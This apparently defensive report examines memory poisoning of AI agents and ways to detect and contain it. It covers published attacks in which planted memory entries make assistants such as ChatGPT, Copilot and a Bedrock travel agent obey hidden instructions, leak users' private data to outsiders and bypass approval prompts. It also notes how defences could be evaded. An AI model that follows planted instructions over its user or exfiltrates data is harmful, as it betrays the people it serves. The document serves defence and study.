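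Scheduled deletion with a 30-day retention window keeps a bad entry for 30 days, so the monthly review above does worse than deleting everything after a month. By the formula, review removes a bad entry sooner on average than a retention window as long as the review interval only if 1/*d* − 1/2 is less than 1, which means that *d* must exceed two thirds.

Some bad entries last much longer than the average, however. At *d* = 0.5, one in eight survives three reviews. That figure assumes each review is an independent chance to catch the entry, which is optimistic because a reviewer who found an entry plausible last week will probably find it plausible again. A reviewer who reads only the changes since the last approved snapshot won't see the entry again, because the mistaken approval made it part of the baseline. If one bad entry in ten is impossible for reviewers to recognise, the average delay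 over all bad entries is infinite, however often they review.

Occasional full reviews by a different person or model would help with repeated mistakes. A hard age limit would remove the injected entries that no reviewer recognises. With weekly reviews and *d* = 0.5, adding a 28-day limit reduces the average delay only from 10.5 to 9.8 days for entries that reviewers can recognise, but it caps the delay at 28 days for those they can't. Operators could exempt entries that the user has explicitly confirmed, so that the limit deletes fewer genuine memories.

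### Tracing harm back to an entry

The value of *d* depends on how reviewers find bad entries. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for finding them after an agent has visibly done something harmful. The method combines two scores, one from replaying the harmful event and one from looking for contradictions in the stored memory.

For the replay score, the auditor takes an entry out of memory and runs the same request again. If *h* is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, the entry's score for that event is

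*h*(original output) − *h*(output without the entry)

The entry gets a point if the harm stops without it. The auditor repeats this for every entry the agent retrieved in every harmful event and adds up each entry's points. The auditor deletes nothing until all the scores are in, so an early deletion can't distort a later test.

The second score comes from a graph in which each entry is a node, linked to entries on similar subjects. A language model trained to recognise contradictions rates how strongly each linked pair conflicts. An entry's anomaly score is the sum of these ratings, each weighted by how similar the two subjects are, so an entry that contradicts its closest neighbours scores high. The auditor scales both scores, ranks entries by 0.6 × replay + 0.4 × anomaly, and removes those at the top.

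Tan and colleagues used an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user gets the agent to store malicious records by asking it questions. In the question-answering task, the planted records made the agent shift its multiple-choice answers whenever a question contained a certain word. In the shopping task, they steered requests for toothbrushes to one company's product, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the purchase. Planted records made up 20% of the store for question answering and 15% for shopping.

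The table gives the attack success rate before the audit and after deleting entries chosen by several methods. The three simple baselines deleted the same number of entries as the full method.

| Task and model | Before | Random deletion | Most often retrieved | Contradicts nearest entries | Replay only | Graph only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
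| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 58.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 69.2% | 78.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 82.2% | 77.2% | 67.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 77.7% | 66.2% | 79.1% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of entries at random lowered attack success by at most 2.3 percentage points, which is good evidence that targeted removal works by choosing the right entries.

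The attack success rates of zero appear only with the 0.6 weighting. At 0.4 or 0.8, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded, and an operator could not find the best value without a labelled attack to test on. Tan and colleagues also measured success on the same tasks that supplied the harmful events, so the figures describe the repair of known failures. With 20% of the store poisoned, the main results for DeepSeek on questions give 10%, but a separate analysis of poisoning levels gives 0%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

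The method stops working when planted entries make up about a quarter of the store, which takes only two planted entries for a new user with six genuine ones. At 25%, attack success on questions was still 60% for GPT-4o, 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for DeepSeek. At 24% on the shopping task, it was at least 80% for all three. If several planted entries can each cause the harm alone, removing any one of them doesn't prevent it, so they all score zero on replay. They also agree with one another, so they stand out less in the graph. Tan and colleagues suggest rollback or cleaning the whole store in such cases.

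The need for observed harm is a bigger obstacle to routine review. If nobody has noticed anything wrong, reviewers have no event to replay and must rely on the graph alone, which left 32% to 50% of attacks working. Even after an incident, the auditor needs to know or reconstruct which entries the agent retrieved. The approach is therefore better suited to investigating a reported leak than to a weekly inspection of a store that seems fine. Reviewers could run test tasks to create the missing events, but they would first have to guess which tasks bring out the harm.

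### Repairing memory without reading it

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, try to clean a memory store between tasks without waiting for harm. Their method, DREAM, works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search system uses to compare meanings. It adds random noise to each entry's embedding and scores how well the entry withstands it. One part of the score is how similar the noisy embedding remains to the original. Another compares that similarity with the noisy embedding's similarity to the average of the whole store. A third is calculated from the first.

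DREAM treats entries that score more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean as suspect and lowers their weight over repeated rounds. Because the search multiplies similarity by weight, suspect entries gradually stop reaching the model. The threshold is strict enough that, if scores followed a bell curve, about a fifth of a clean store would fall below it in each round. Genuine entries therefore need to regain weight, which they can do by contributing to successful tasks.

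Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with other defences, including a model auditor, under the MINJA attack. The auditor read the entries the agent had just retrieved and removed anything manipulative or incoherent before the agent used them. Two tests used hospital records (eICU and MIMIC-III) and one used general-knowledge questions (StrategyQA).

| Test | Model | No defence | Model auditor | DREAM |
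|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.7% | 72.7% | 1.6% |
| eICU | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% | 100% | 0% |
| MIMIC-III | GPT-5.4-mini | 63.4% | 65.3% | 0% |
| MIMIC-III | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7% | 4.2% | 0% |
| StrategyQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.8% | 0% | 12.0% |
| StrategyQA | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 20.8% | 2.8% |

The auditor's results range from complete success to complete failure, so an operator can't take a value of *d* from another system and should measure it by planting harmless test entries. A scheduled review could do better than the auditor, which was given only a few retrieved entries at a time, without their sources or an earlier snapshot. DREAM also preserved more of the agent's ordinary ability than the auditor did. On eICU with GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy was 77.0% with DREAM, 58.3% with the auditor and 69.5% with no defence.

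DREAM may not do as well elsewhere. Because the noise has no preferred direction, the first and third parts of the score can separate entries only if their embeddings differ in length. Those parts would be useless in a store that scales all embeddings to the same length. Giving entries credit for successful tasks is also risky. The Unit 42 assistant booked the flight correctly while leaking the details, so the malicious entry would have received credit.

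Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the probe works could design entries to withstand it, though they think this would take a much stronger attacker than current research assumes. They may be underestimating the risk, since the method is now public and an attacker could practise on a copy of a common embedding model.

### Entries that look harmless

Some entries pass inspection because nothing in them is harmful yet. An attacker can split a false claim across several plausible entries that do damage only when the agent retrieves them together. An entry can also have no effect until a condition is met, such as the preparation of a month-end report. Gao and colleagues compared both kinds of attack with single, openly harmful entries. The table shows how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted, averaged over their ten models.

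| Planted content | No defence | Consistency check before storage | Model judge before storage | Ranking by source reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful entry | 45.4% | 4.8% | 12.1% | 43.7% |
| Claim split across entries | 51.7% | 22.5% | 22.4% | 17.0% |
| Entry that waits for a condition | 76.7% | 27.8% | 19.2% | 71.8% |

A check before storage examines the pieces of a split claim one at a time, often weeks apart. One of the better arguments for periodic review is that it can examine them together. Lin and colleagues make a related point about slow drift, in which a cluster of slightly biased entries may change an agent's behaviour long before any one of them would trigger a safety classifier.

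Reviewers still have to compare the right entries. A store of 200 entries contains 19,900 pairs, and a claim may be split into three or more parts, so testing every combination is impractical. Grouping entries by subject and source is more practical. The figures for source reliability support this, since ranking by source did more against split claims than either check before storage, although it did little against the other attacks. Once entries are grouped, a reviewer could remove a whole group from one source and see whether the agent's answers change.

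To detect entries that stay dormant until some condition holds, Gao and colleagues measure how much an entry affects the answer under that condition and subtract its effect in ordinary circumstances. A large difference suggests a dormant instruction. When they removed such an entry and reran the task with the condition in place, 92.2% of the corrupted answers became clean. However, they already knew which entry they had planted and what would trigger it, which a reviewer would not know.

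A reviewer who reruns a few ordinary requests on today's date could easily conclude that a dangerous entry is safe, because its instruction may be tied to a different time or to a combination of cues that those requests lack. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compares trigger conditions on two Qwen3.5 models, with 50 cases for each type. Instructions tied to a time succeeded in 88% of cases on one model and 82% on the other, and those tied to combinations of harmless-looking cues succeeded in 78% and 72%. Instructions tied to the tool call in a later request succeeded in 12%.

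The condition is often written in the entry, so reviewers can look for dates, recurring events and phrases such as "whenever", then test the entry in a sandbox by changing the clock or requesting the report it names. Reviewers can quarantine an entry without a successful test if it would send data to an outside address under any condition. The user can confirm whether the arrangement is real, and if nobody can confirm it, removing the entry does little harm.

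In the shared-document attack that Microsoft (2026) describes, nothing enters memory until a later message triggers the hidden instructions. A reviewer who inspects the memory store before then would find nothing suspicious and would be right to approve it. To catch this attack before it takes effect, the review also has to cover saved conversations and any shared documents the agent can reopen.

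## Finding anomalous memory writes in the logs

A planted memory entry can be identical to a genuine one, so a reviewer can't always tell them apart by reading them. For example, an agent may have stored that the user keeps exported reports in a certain shared folder. The entry is useful if the user typed that, but it is probably an attack if the agent wrote it while reading a stranger's email. A log of memory writes can help, because it can show what the agent was reading at the time, whether anyone asked it to remember something, and what the entry contained before.

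Software can also scan the log continuously and flag a few writes for people to check. With weekly reviews, the first review after a bad write comes 3.5 days later on average, but an alert can reach an analyst the same day.

### What a useful record contains

For each memory write, an investigator would want the following.

| Field | What it helps an investigator work out |
|---|---|
| Time | Which events came before and after the write |
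| User and agent | Whose memory changed, and whether other people's memories changed in the same way |
| Session | What else happened in the conversation that led to the write |
| Source content | Which page, email or file the agent had read |
| Tool call | Whether the agent saved the entry during the conversation or a background process did so later |
| Old and new text | Exactly what the write added, removed or reworded |
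| Parent entries | Which earlier entries went into a summary or merged fact |
| Later retrievals | Which sessions received the entry and may have acted on it |

A timestamp alone is not enough to connect a write with its cause, because many systems write to memory in the background. An entry from a morning conversation may appear in the log while the user is busy with something else. A session identifier links the entry to the conversation it came from.

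Records of parent entries and later retrievals let the investigator trace an attack in both directions. If a web page turns out to be malicious, the investigator can list the entries that came from it, then the summaries that drew on those entries, then every session that retrieved any of them. After a leak, the investigator can follow the same links back from the affected session to the page.

The agent should not be able to edit the log, since a hijacked agent could remove the evidence. A log that keeps the full text of each memory write will contain the attacker's instructions, so a model that searches it for attacks is exposed to them. That model should have no tools except one for raising an alert.

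### What Copilot and Bedrock record

When a memory changes, Microsoft 365 Copilot records that in the organisation's audit log. Microsoft exposes this as a field called MemoryUpdated in Defender, its threat-detection suite, and Sentinel, its log-analysis service. Analysts can join the field to other records and build alerts on it.

The most useful of those other records is the one Copilot creates for each interaction. According to Microsoft's documentation, it identifies the user, the time, the application, and the files, emails or sites Copilot accessed. Each accessed item can carry a flag, XPIADetected, which shows whether Microsoft's software found an indirect prompt injection in it. A memory update in the same conversation as a flagged email is an obvious one to investigate. KQL Search, a public collection of queries for Microsoft's security logs, includes a query that lists flagged items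 by conversation thread. An analyst could extend it to include memory updates.

These logs mostly hold metadata. Microsoft's (2026) playbook for investigating Copilot starts with who used it and when, moves on to what it accessed, and only then considers alerts such as suspected injections. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that the audit logs leave out the full text of prompts and responses. The playbook directs investigators to separate Microsoft compliance tools for that text and for the content of memories. An analyst can therefore learn from the log that a memory changed but needs those tools to see what it now contains.

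Seeing what the memory used to contain is even harder. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed a feature in development that would keep earlier versions of Copilot's memory items for investigators, with release planned for September. It would cover the memories a user saved and the details Copilot inferred from chat history. Microsoft says it aims to provide a complete trail from the source content to the stored memory to its influence on later interactions.

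Unit 42 describes two Amazon Bedrock features that can give investigators more of the text. Model invocation logs record every prompt and response, while the trace shows the agent's reasoning steps, tool use and interactions with memory. Since Bedrock Agents uses a model to summarise each session, the invocation log should contain both the summary and the material that went into it, so an investigator can compare them.

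Either product's records are useful only if they are complete. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the security researcher Zack Korman found a way to make Copilot use a file without the audit event including its name. Until Microsoft fixed this, a memory write based on a malicious file could have looked as though no file was involved. Operators can test for such gaps by asking the agent to read a harmless marked document and remember something from it, then checking that the log shows both the read and the memory write.

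### Signals that a write may be malicious

The simplest signal is a memory write soon after the agent reads something an outsider could have written. Email deserves particular attention. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, has seen it used for memory poisoning more often than any other route.

The hard part is choosing how far back from a memory write to search for outside content. In the hypothetical shared-document attack that Microsoft describes, the write happens days after the reading and in an unrelated conversation, so a search limited to one hour or one thread would miss the connection. But if a user reads some outside content on 20% of days, independently from day to day, a two-week search would flag nearly every write, because the chance of at least one such day in that period is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96%. A reasonable compromise is to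 search a short period for ordinary outside content and a longer one for items that an injection detector has flagged.

A write that matches nothing the user asked for is also suspicious. Copilot runs Microsoft's Task Adherence check on every explicit memory write to look for tool calls that don't fit the user's intent. Background writes are harder to judge this way because they normally happen without a request. For those, the system can check whether the subject of the new entry came up in anything the user typed.

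The content of a change can also help identify anomalous writes. A preference rarely needs to contain a web address or an instruction about what to do whenever some event occurs. Any change to the agent's approval rules should trigger an alert, whatever its source, because Microsoft's red team saw a policy stored in poisoned memory bypass the prompts that ask a person to approve an action.

Some patterns appear only across many writes. A burst of new entries may indicate an automated attack, and near-identical entries in forty employees' memories may come from one malicious document. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) describes two other defences that use such patterns. MIVL scores each new entry partly on the timing of writes, and MEMSHIELD checks the entries an agent has just retrieved for bursts and shared sources.

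Harmless activity can also produce these patterns. The Copilot playbook treats more than 50 events per user in an hour as unusual, but TechInformed notes that heavy users and automated workflows can exceed that. The threshold also applies to all Copilot events, so an operator would need a separate baseline for memory writes. A company announcement about a new expenses policy could produce forty similar entries. An attacker who plants one entry in one person's memory creates neither pattern.

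The most specific signal comes later, when the agent contacts an address that is in its memory but that the user has not mentioned in the current session. Few genuine preferences would cause this, but the agent may already be sending data by then.

A rule that David Alonso published in May 2026, included in KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, combines some of these ideas. One part flags changes to an agent's memory or instructions if someone other than the agent's owner made them or if they contain a phrase typical of prompt injection. Another part looks for the same suspicious phrase in at least three of an agent's conversations in a week. The rule comes without error rates. The first part can miss an injected write that runs under the owner's account and phrases a false statement as a normal preference, since it would contain none of the listed phrases. The conversation search needs the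 text of Copilot's responses, which the audit log may not contain in full.

### Applying the signals to the Unit 42 summary

Unit 42 did not test detection, so applying these signals to its travel assistant is hypothetical and relies on the details it published. The relevant write is the session summary, which contained an extra topic that had a name like "validation goal" and included a web address.

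The session would match the timing signal because the assistant had just read an outside page, but so would every other session in which a traveller asked it to read one. The rate of writes would look normal, with one summary for one session. A search for similar text across users would find nothing because there was only one victim.

Checking whether a user request explains the summary works better, provided the system checks each topic separately. The victim's question about national parks accounts for most of the summary but not for the extra topic. However, the attacker's page also contained an invented exchange between a user and the assistant, and software that searched the summariser's whole input for a matching request could find the fake one. The software should compare each topic only with the application's own record of what the user typed.

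The extra topic is unusual in itself, but it does not prove an attack. AWS's default template requires one topic for the user's goals and one for the assistant's actions, and it allows others where they apply. An operator could count the third topics in ordinary summaries by name to see which are common and which are rare.

A rule that flags any web address would be too broad here. The template instructs the model to record every detail of the assistant's actions, including the parameters it used, so a faithful summary of the session would contain the address of the park guide. A better rule would flag addresses that the user did not supply. An attacker could evade it by collecting the stolen data at the same site that hosts the page, which would leave the unexplained topic as the main clue.

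The later leak is easier to detect because the assistant sent the booking details to the address stored in the summary. The victim had given it no link to read in that session, and booking a flight doesn't ordinarily require an outside web page. The trace would show the tool call, and the invocation log would show the same address in the memory that Bedrock had added to the prompt. An alert based on both would be convincing and could have prevented a second leak, but it would have stopped the first only if the system had checked the request before sending it.

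In this example, the best early evidence is a rare topic that the user's own messages don't explain. Detecting it requires the full text of the session and the summary, which a metadata log would not contain.

### When the user appears to have asked

Some planted entries have a matching user request. When someone clicks one of the promotional "summarise" links that Microsoft studied, the pre-filled prompt arrives as that person's own message, so comparing the memory write with the user's request would show no mismatch.

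Microsoft's researchers found these links in email traffic. The companies behind them were all real businesses, from 14 industries including health and finance, and one was a security vendor. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that add such links to a website as buttons. They counted attempts, so the study doesn't establish how many assistants stored the instruction. Microsoft says success varied by assistant and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot.

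The researchers recommend detecting these attempts by searching for the links instead of the memory writes. They supply queries for links in email, links in Teams messages, and links that users clicked. Each query looks for AI assistant URLs whose pre-filled prompt contains words such as "remember", "trusted" or "citation". The sample queries cover a week, and analysts can extend them to 30 days.

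Searching for links lets employers cover assistants from several companies, including some whose memory logs they may be unable to see. The same search works on web proxy logs and browser history. Its results only narrow down where to look, because it would match a harmless link that asks an assistant to cite its sources and miss a malicious link that used different wording. For Copilot, an analyst could check whether the users who clicked had a memory update shortly afterwards. For other assistants, the next step may be to ask those users to check their saved memories.

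### MemSentry's checks before a write

Roy and Basu's MemSentry uses similar information to check a proposed write before the system saves it. It then accepts the write, holds it for human review or quarantines it. MemSentry was designed for agents that help run a company's systems, where a false memory might lead the agent to ignore security alerts from a particular server.

MemSentry gives the source a trust value *T* of 0 if it is outside the organisation and unverified, 1 if it is inside and verified, and 0.5 for the two mixed cases. A classifier rates how dangerous the content is (*r*). The system then works out what share of the company's components the write could affect (*B*), including those that depend on the ones it names. It also calculates what share of the affected components the requester has no authority over, giving more weight to critical ones (*A*), and how far the write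 would lower overall security (*D*). For potentially harmful writes, the risk score is

0.25(1 − *T*) + 0.30*r* + 0.20*A* + 0.15 · min(5*D*, 1) + 0.10*B*

MemSentry quarantines any write that scores 0.70 or higher, and everything from an unverified outside source regardless of score. It accepts an ordinary write only if the write scores 0.30 or lower and comes from a source with *T* above 0.5, among other conditions. It also records the values and rules behind each decision, which would be a useful addition to a write log.

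Roy and Basu tested MemSentry on scenarios that GPT-4 generated, using 700 to train the classifiers and 300 to measure results. MemSentry quarantined every attack in the test set with each of the four classifiers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the rule about unverified outside sources produces the same result without analysing the text. That rule would also quarantine every useful fact that an agent learned from a public web page.

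The best classifier was right in 91.7% of cases. The published scores imply that its 25 errors were all among the 90 writes that should have gone to human review. MemSentry quarantined 14 of those 25 writes and accepted the other 11 without review. The number of wrongly quarantined writes was the same with all four classifiers, which suggests that the rules caused those errors.

The system can never quarantine a write from a verified insider. With *T* at 1, the first term of the score is zero, and MemSentry's formula for *D* also gives zero. The score is then at most 0.27 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.57, which requires the highest danger rating in the fixed list of categories, 0.90, and the maximum values for *A* and *B*. Roy and Basu chose to send dangerous insider requests to human review instead. When they simulated an insider with authority over every component, the best classifier sent 91% of the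 review cases to review, but the worst sent only 2.7%.

The choice of source label is critical for indirect prompt injection. In the Unit 42 attack, the session belonged to a legitimate user, but the instruction came from a web page. MemSentry could not quarantine the summary if an operator labelled it with the user's trust level. With the page's trust level, MemSentry would quarantine it automatically, along with every other summary that included content from an unverified page.

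The classifiers also often missed small differences in meaning. Roy and Basu wrote ten pairs of nearly identical requests that called for different decisions. In one pair, an engineer asks the agent to store a new rating for a server, with the server owner's approval in one request and without it in the other. The best classifier got both requests right in three of the ten pairs, and two classifiers got both right in none. In the server example, a separate log field for approvals would remove the need for a model to infer from the wording whether the owner had approved.

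### Why most alerts are false

Because malicious entries are rare, alerts on individual writes produce many false alarms, as scheduled review does. Suppose an organisation's agents make 10,000 memory writes a day, of which 2 are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of malicious writes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones will raise about 100 false alarms a day and catch 1.8 malicious writes on average, so only about 1.8% of its alerts will be for malicious writes. At five minutes per alert, checking them all takes about eight and a half hours a day.

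For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.018% of genuine writes, or roughly one in 5,500. Few single signals are likely to be that precise. A rule that quarantines every write drawing on outside sources would hold back far more genuine writes than a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them. If a tenth of genuine writes drew on such sources, the rule would hold back about 1,000 of them a day to stop two attacks.

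Requiring several signals to agree reduces false alarms. In the table, each signal catches 90% of malicious writes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones.

| Condition for an alert | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| Either of two signals | 1.98 | 199 | 1.0% |
| Both signals, with independent errors | 1.62 | 1 | 62% |
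| Both signals, with overlapping errors | 1.62 | 10 | 14% |
| Three signals, with independent errors | 1.46 | 0.01 | 99% |

The row with overlapping errors assumes that the second signal also flags a tenth of the genuine writes that the first one wrongly flagged. Some overlap is likely. For example, a summary of a web page often contains a web address, so checks for outside content and for addresses will wrongly flag many of the same writes. The best combinations use different kinds of evidence, such as the source of the text, the user's own messages and the behaviour of other users.

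Weaker signals can be useful together as well. Each one changes the odds that a write is malicious by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of malicious writes with the signal ÷ share of genuine writes with the signal

In this example, 2 of every 10,000 memory writes are malicious, so the odds that a write is malicious are 1 to 4,999 before considering any signals. Suppose that 95% of malicious writes and 20% of genuine ones follow untrusted content, a ratio of 4.75. Suppose also that 80% of malicious writes and 30% of genuine ones have no matching user request, a ratio of about 2.7, and that 70% of malicious writes and 2% of genuine ones contain a web address or standing instruction, a ratio of 35. If the signals are independent, their ratios multiply to about 443, which raises the chance that a write with all three is malicious from 0.02% to about 8%.

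An analyst who investigated only the writes with all three signals would see about 13 alerts a day, one of them real. Checking these alerts would take about an hour but miss nearly half of the attacks. To catch some of the missed attacks, the operator can score each write by adding the logarithms of the ratios for the signals present. A write with two strong signals can then rank above one with three weak ones. The highest-ranked writes would go to an analyst, and for lower-ranked ones the operator could ask the user whether the entry is correct.

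Operators can closely estimate a rule's false-alarm rate from the share of past writes it flags in their own logs, since nearly all writes are genuine. They can again estimate the detection rate with planted test entries, provided these arrive through the same routes an attacker would use. Grouping alerts by source also helps, because one malicious document shared with forty people then leads to one investigation.

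By these calculations, a match between a stored address and an outgoing request could be stronger evidence than all three earlier signals combined. If it appeared for half of malicious entries and only 0.01% of genuine ones, its likelihood ratio would be 5,000, and about half of the alerts based on that signal alone would be real.

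## The case for prevention: data already sent cannot be recalled

Deleting a memory entry removes it from the operator's store, but the attacker keeps whatever the agent has already sent. Expiry and review have the same limit because they act on stored entries, and log alerts often arrive after the agent has acted. Supporters of prevention conclude that operators should invest first in controls that work before data leaves.

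### A leak on day 3 and a purge on day 7

Suppose an email assistant reads a stranger's message on day 0 and stores a hidden instruction from it to copy anything the user writes about taxes to an outside address. On day 3, the user asks about deductions and mentions an employer, a salary and a savings account. The assistant answers the question and sends the attacker a copy of the user's message. On day 7, a scheduled purge empties the memory.

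The purge stops later leaks if it reaches every copy of the instruction, but it does not undo anything the agent did in the first week.

| What the agent did before day 7 | Situation after the purge |
|---|---|
| Sent the user's tax details to the attacker | The attacker still has them |
| Sent messages to other people in the user's name | The recipients still have them and may have acted on them |
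| Bought something | The order stands unless the seller accepts a cancellation |
| Changed or deleted a file | The file stays that way until someone restores an earlier version |

A one-day lifetime would have removed the instruction in time, but the default lifetimes of 15 to 30 days would not have. Under the earlier exposure formula, those defaults mostly limit repeat activations.

The first activation may also be the most damaging. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) tested planted instructions that wait until the user raises a sensitive subject, such as health, tax or a legal dispute. An attack on the simulated email assistant counted as successful only if the attacker received all the personal details in the user's message. With no memory defence and 100 harmless sessions between the injection and the sensitive question, up to 100% of attacks succeeded with Gemini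 3.1 Pro and 85% with GPT-5-mini. The researchers used software to refine the emails for each memory design, so these rates apply to a determined attacker.

With one session a day, a 30-day retention window would have removed the instruction long before the hundredth session. But the user could just as easily have mentioned a diagnosis in the first week, and leaking it again later would have added little harm.

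### ChatGPT's memory, 2024 to 2025

In April 2023, OpenAI received a report that injected instructions could make ChatGPT leak data through the web addresses of images it displayed. That December, it introduced a safety check on addresses, but only in the web version. The iPhone and Android apps remained vulnerable, and the macOS app that OpenAI launched in 2024 was vulnerable too.

Memory made the weakness more serious. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, security researcher Johann Rehberger describes how a web page or document could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, which carried it into every new conversation. The macOS app then kept sending the attacker the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

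OpenAI had received a report in May 2024 that outsiders could plant memories, but closed it as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. It received a demonstration of the full attack in June and fixed the macOS app in September by blocking the outgoing channel. Rehberger pointed out that untrusted content could still write to memory and advised users to review their memories regularly. The Hacker News quoted OpenAI's explanation that deleting a chat does not erase memories made from it, so a user who deleted only the suspicious conversation would have left the instruction in place.

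Researchers later found other ways to make ChatGPT leak data through planted memories. In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* reported that ChatGPT passed some browsing to a separate model with no access to the user's memories. Tenable still used that model to get ChatGPT to save a malicious memory, and found a way around the address check. The planted memory then made ChatGPT leak private data with every response. Tenable demonstrated this attack on GPT-4o. OpenAI fixed some of the seven problems Tenable found, but several could still be exploited with GPT-5 when Tenable published.

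Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes two further barriers. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat that had already used connectors (links to services such as Gmail), and it could not open an attacker's web addresses from memory. Radware got around both and again made the leak persist across chats. It reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days later.

These were demonstrations by researchers, and the accounts include no real victims. They give some support to both sides. In 2024, closing the outgoing channel in the macOS app stopped the known leak even for users who didn't know they had a planted memory, while deleting memories by hand helped only users who found the planted one. But researchers kept finding new routes, and until OpenAI closed them, removing a planted memory was one of the few ways a user could stop a leak.

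### What has to follow a leak

An operator who finds the tax instruction on day 7 must first work out what data the agent sent and where. Only the record of outgoing messages and tool calls shows what the agent sent, since the instruction shows just what the attacker wanted. If the record doesn't include the content of those messages and calls, the operator should assume that the attacker has everything the agent could read in the affected sessions. The operator should also search other users' outgoing requests for the same address.

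An employer may have no record that data was sent. In one of Radware's attacks, the data left through OpenAI's servers, so the employer's own network logs would presumably not show the transfer.

The operator should revoke exposed passwords and access keys immediately, before the full investigation is complete. Memory needs cleaning before the agent receives new credentials, because a surviving instruction could make the agent leak those too. A security flaw in the agent platform Ruflo shows why no single step is enough. It was a code-execution flaw rather than a prompt injection, but it let attackers steal access keys and alter the agents' memory. Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours, but SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) reports that altered memories could survive it. The recommended response was to replace credentials, audit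 memory and rebuild the software from a clean copy.

Some leaked data can be made useless to the attacker, but some can't.

| Leaked data | What the operator or user can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Access key or password | Revoke and replace it | Anything the attacker did with it beforehand |
| Payment card number | Ask the bank for a new card | Charges already made, which the user may have to dispute |
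| Travel booking | Change or cancel it, perhaps at a cost | The attacker's knowledge of the original plan |
| National identity number | Watch for fraud, since a new number may be hard to get | A risk of fraud that may last for years |
| Medical record or legal correspondence | Warn the people concerned | Permanent loss of confidentiality |

The sample messages in Das and colleagues' tests contain many details of the last kind, including diagnoses, medicines and a custody dispute. Restoring an earlier snapshot of memory would not make any of them private again.

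The organisation may also have legal duties. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach to the supervisory authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It can supply details in stages, but must explain any delay beyond 72 hours. If the risk to the people affected is high, it must also tell them without undue delay.

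The 72 hours start when the organisation discovers the breach. In the example, an operator who discovers the leak on day 7 has until day 10 to report it, even though the data left on day 3. But if a purge deletes the instruction before anyone reads it, the operator may not learn of the leak, and the user would then get no warning that a stranger has their tax details.

### Limits on outgoing requests

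The attack in *Trojan Hippo Bench* requires an agent with long-term memory, a tool that reads untrusted content and a tool that sends data out. An operator can block the attack by removing or restricting any one of these. Restricting the sending tool can work even after the attacker has written to memory and misled the model.

OpenAI describes a preventive check in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). A web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site, because the site's server can log the full address of each request. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, software looks it up in an index of public pages. The crawler that builds this index has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has already found is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. If the address is not in the index, ChatGPT must try another site or show the user a warning.

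OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found it insufficient, because many reputable sites can redirect visitors elsewhere. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, and people may learn to click through them without reading.

A rule like this would probably have stopped the leak from the Unit 42 travel assistant. The assistant's request carried the victim's booking details in the web address, and a public crawler would have had no reason to visit that exact address. Unit 42 recommends restricting which sites the web tool can reach. That could have blocked the attack at two points, because the assistant used the same tool to fetch the malicious page and to send the details out.

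The rule does not cover every way data can leave. The assistant in the tax example sends an email, so it would need a similar rule for recipients, such as asking the user before it first writes to an unfamiliar email address. OpenAI claims only that its safeguard prevents the agent from quietly leaking user data through the URL itself. Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that limited leakage remains possible. He suggests preventing repeated visits to the same URL within a session, which would make leaks harder but not impossible. He also warns that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the safeguard and may leave it out of new features. Similarly, the macOS app launched without the earlier check.

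OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a broader reason to control what agents can send. It compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer limits the refunds they can give because callers will sometimes deceive them. When OpenAI detects that ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but it gives no overall success rate.

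### Filtering and approval before a write

An operator can also try to keep malicious content out of memory. Responding to the attack Unit 42 demonstrated, Amazon said the risk was easy to mitigate and that Bedrock Guardrails provides effective protection when its prompt-attack policy is on. Unit 42 agrees that AWS's built-in protections can mitigate this particular attack, but it reports no run with Guardrails on. Its result therefore doesn't contradict Amazon's claim, but it also doesn't show how often the filter would catch this attack or a reworded one.

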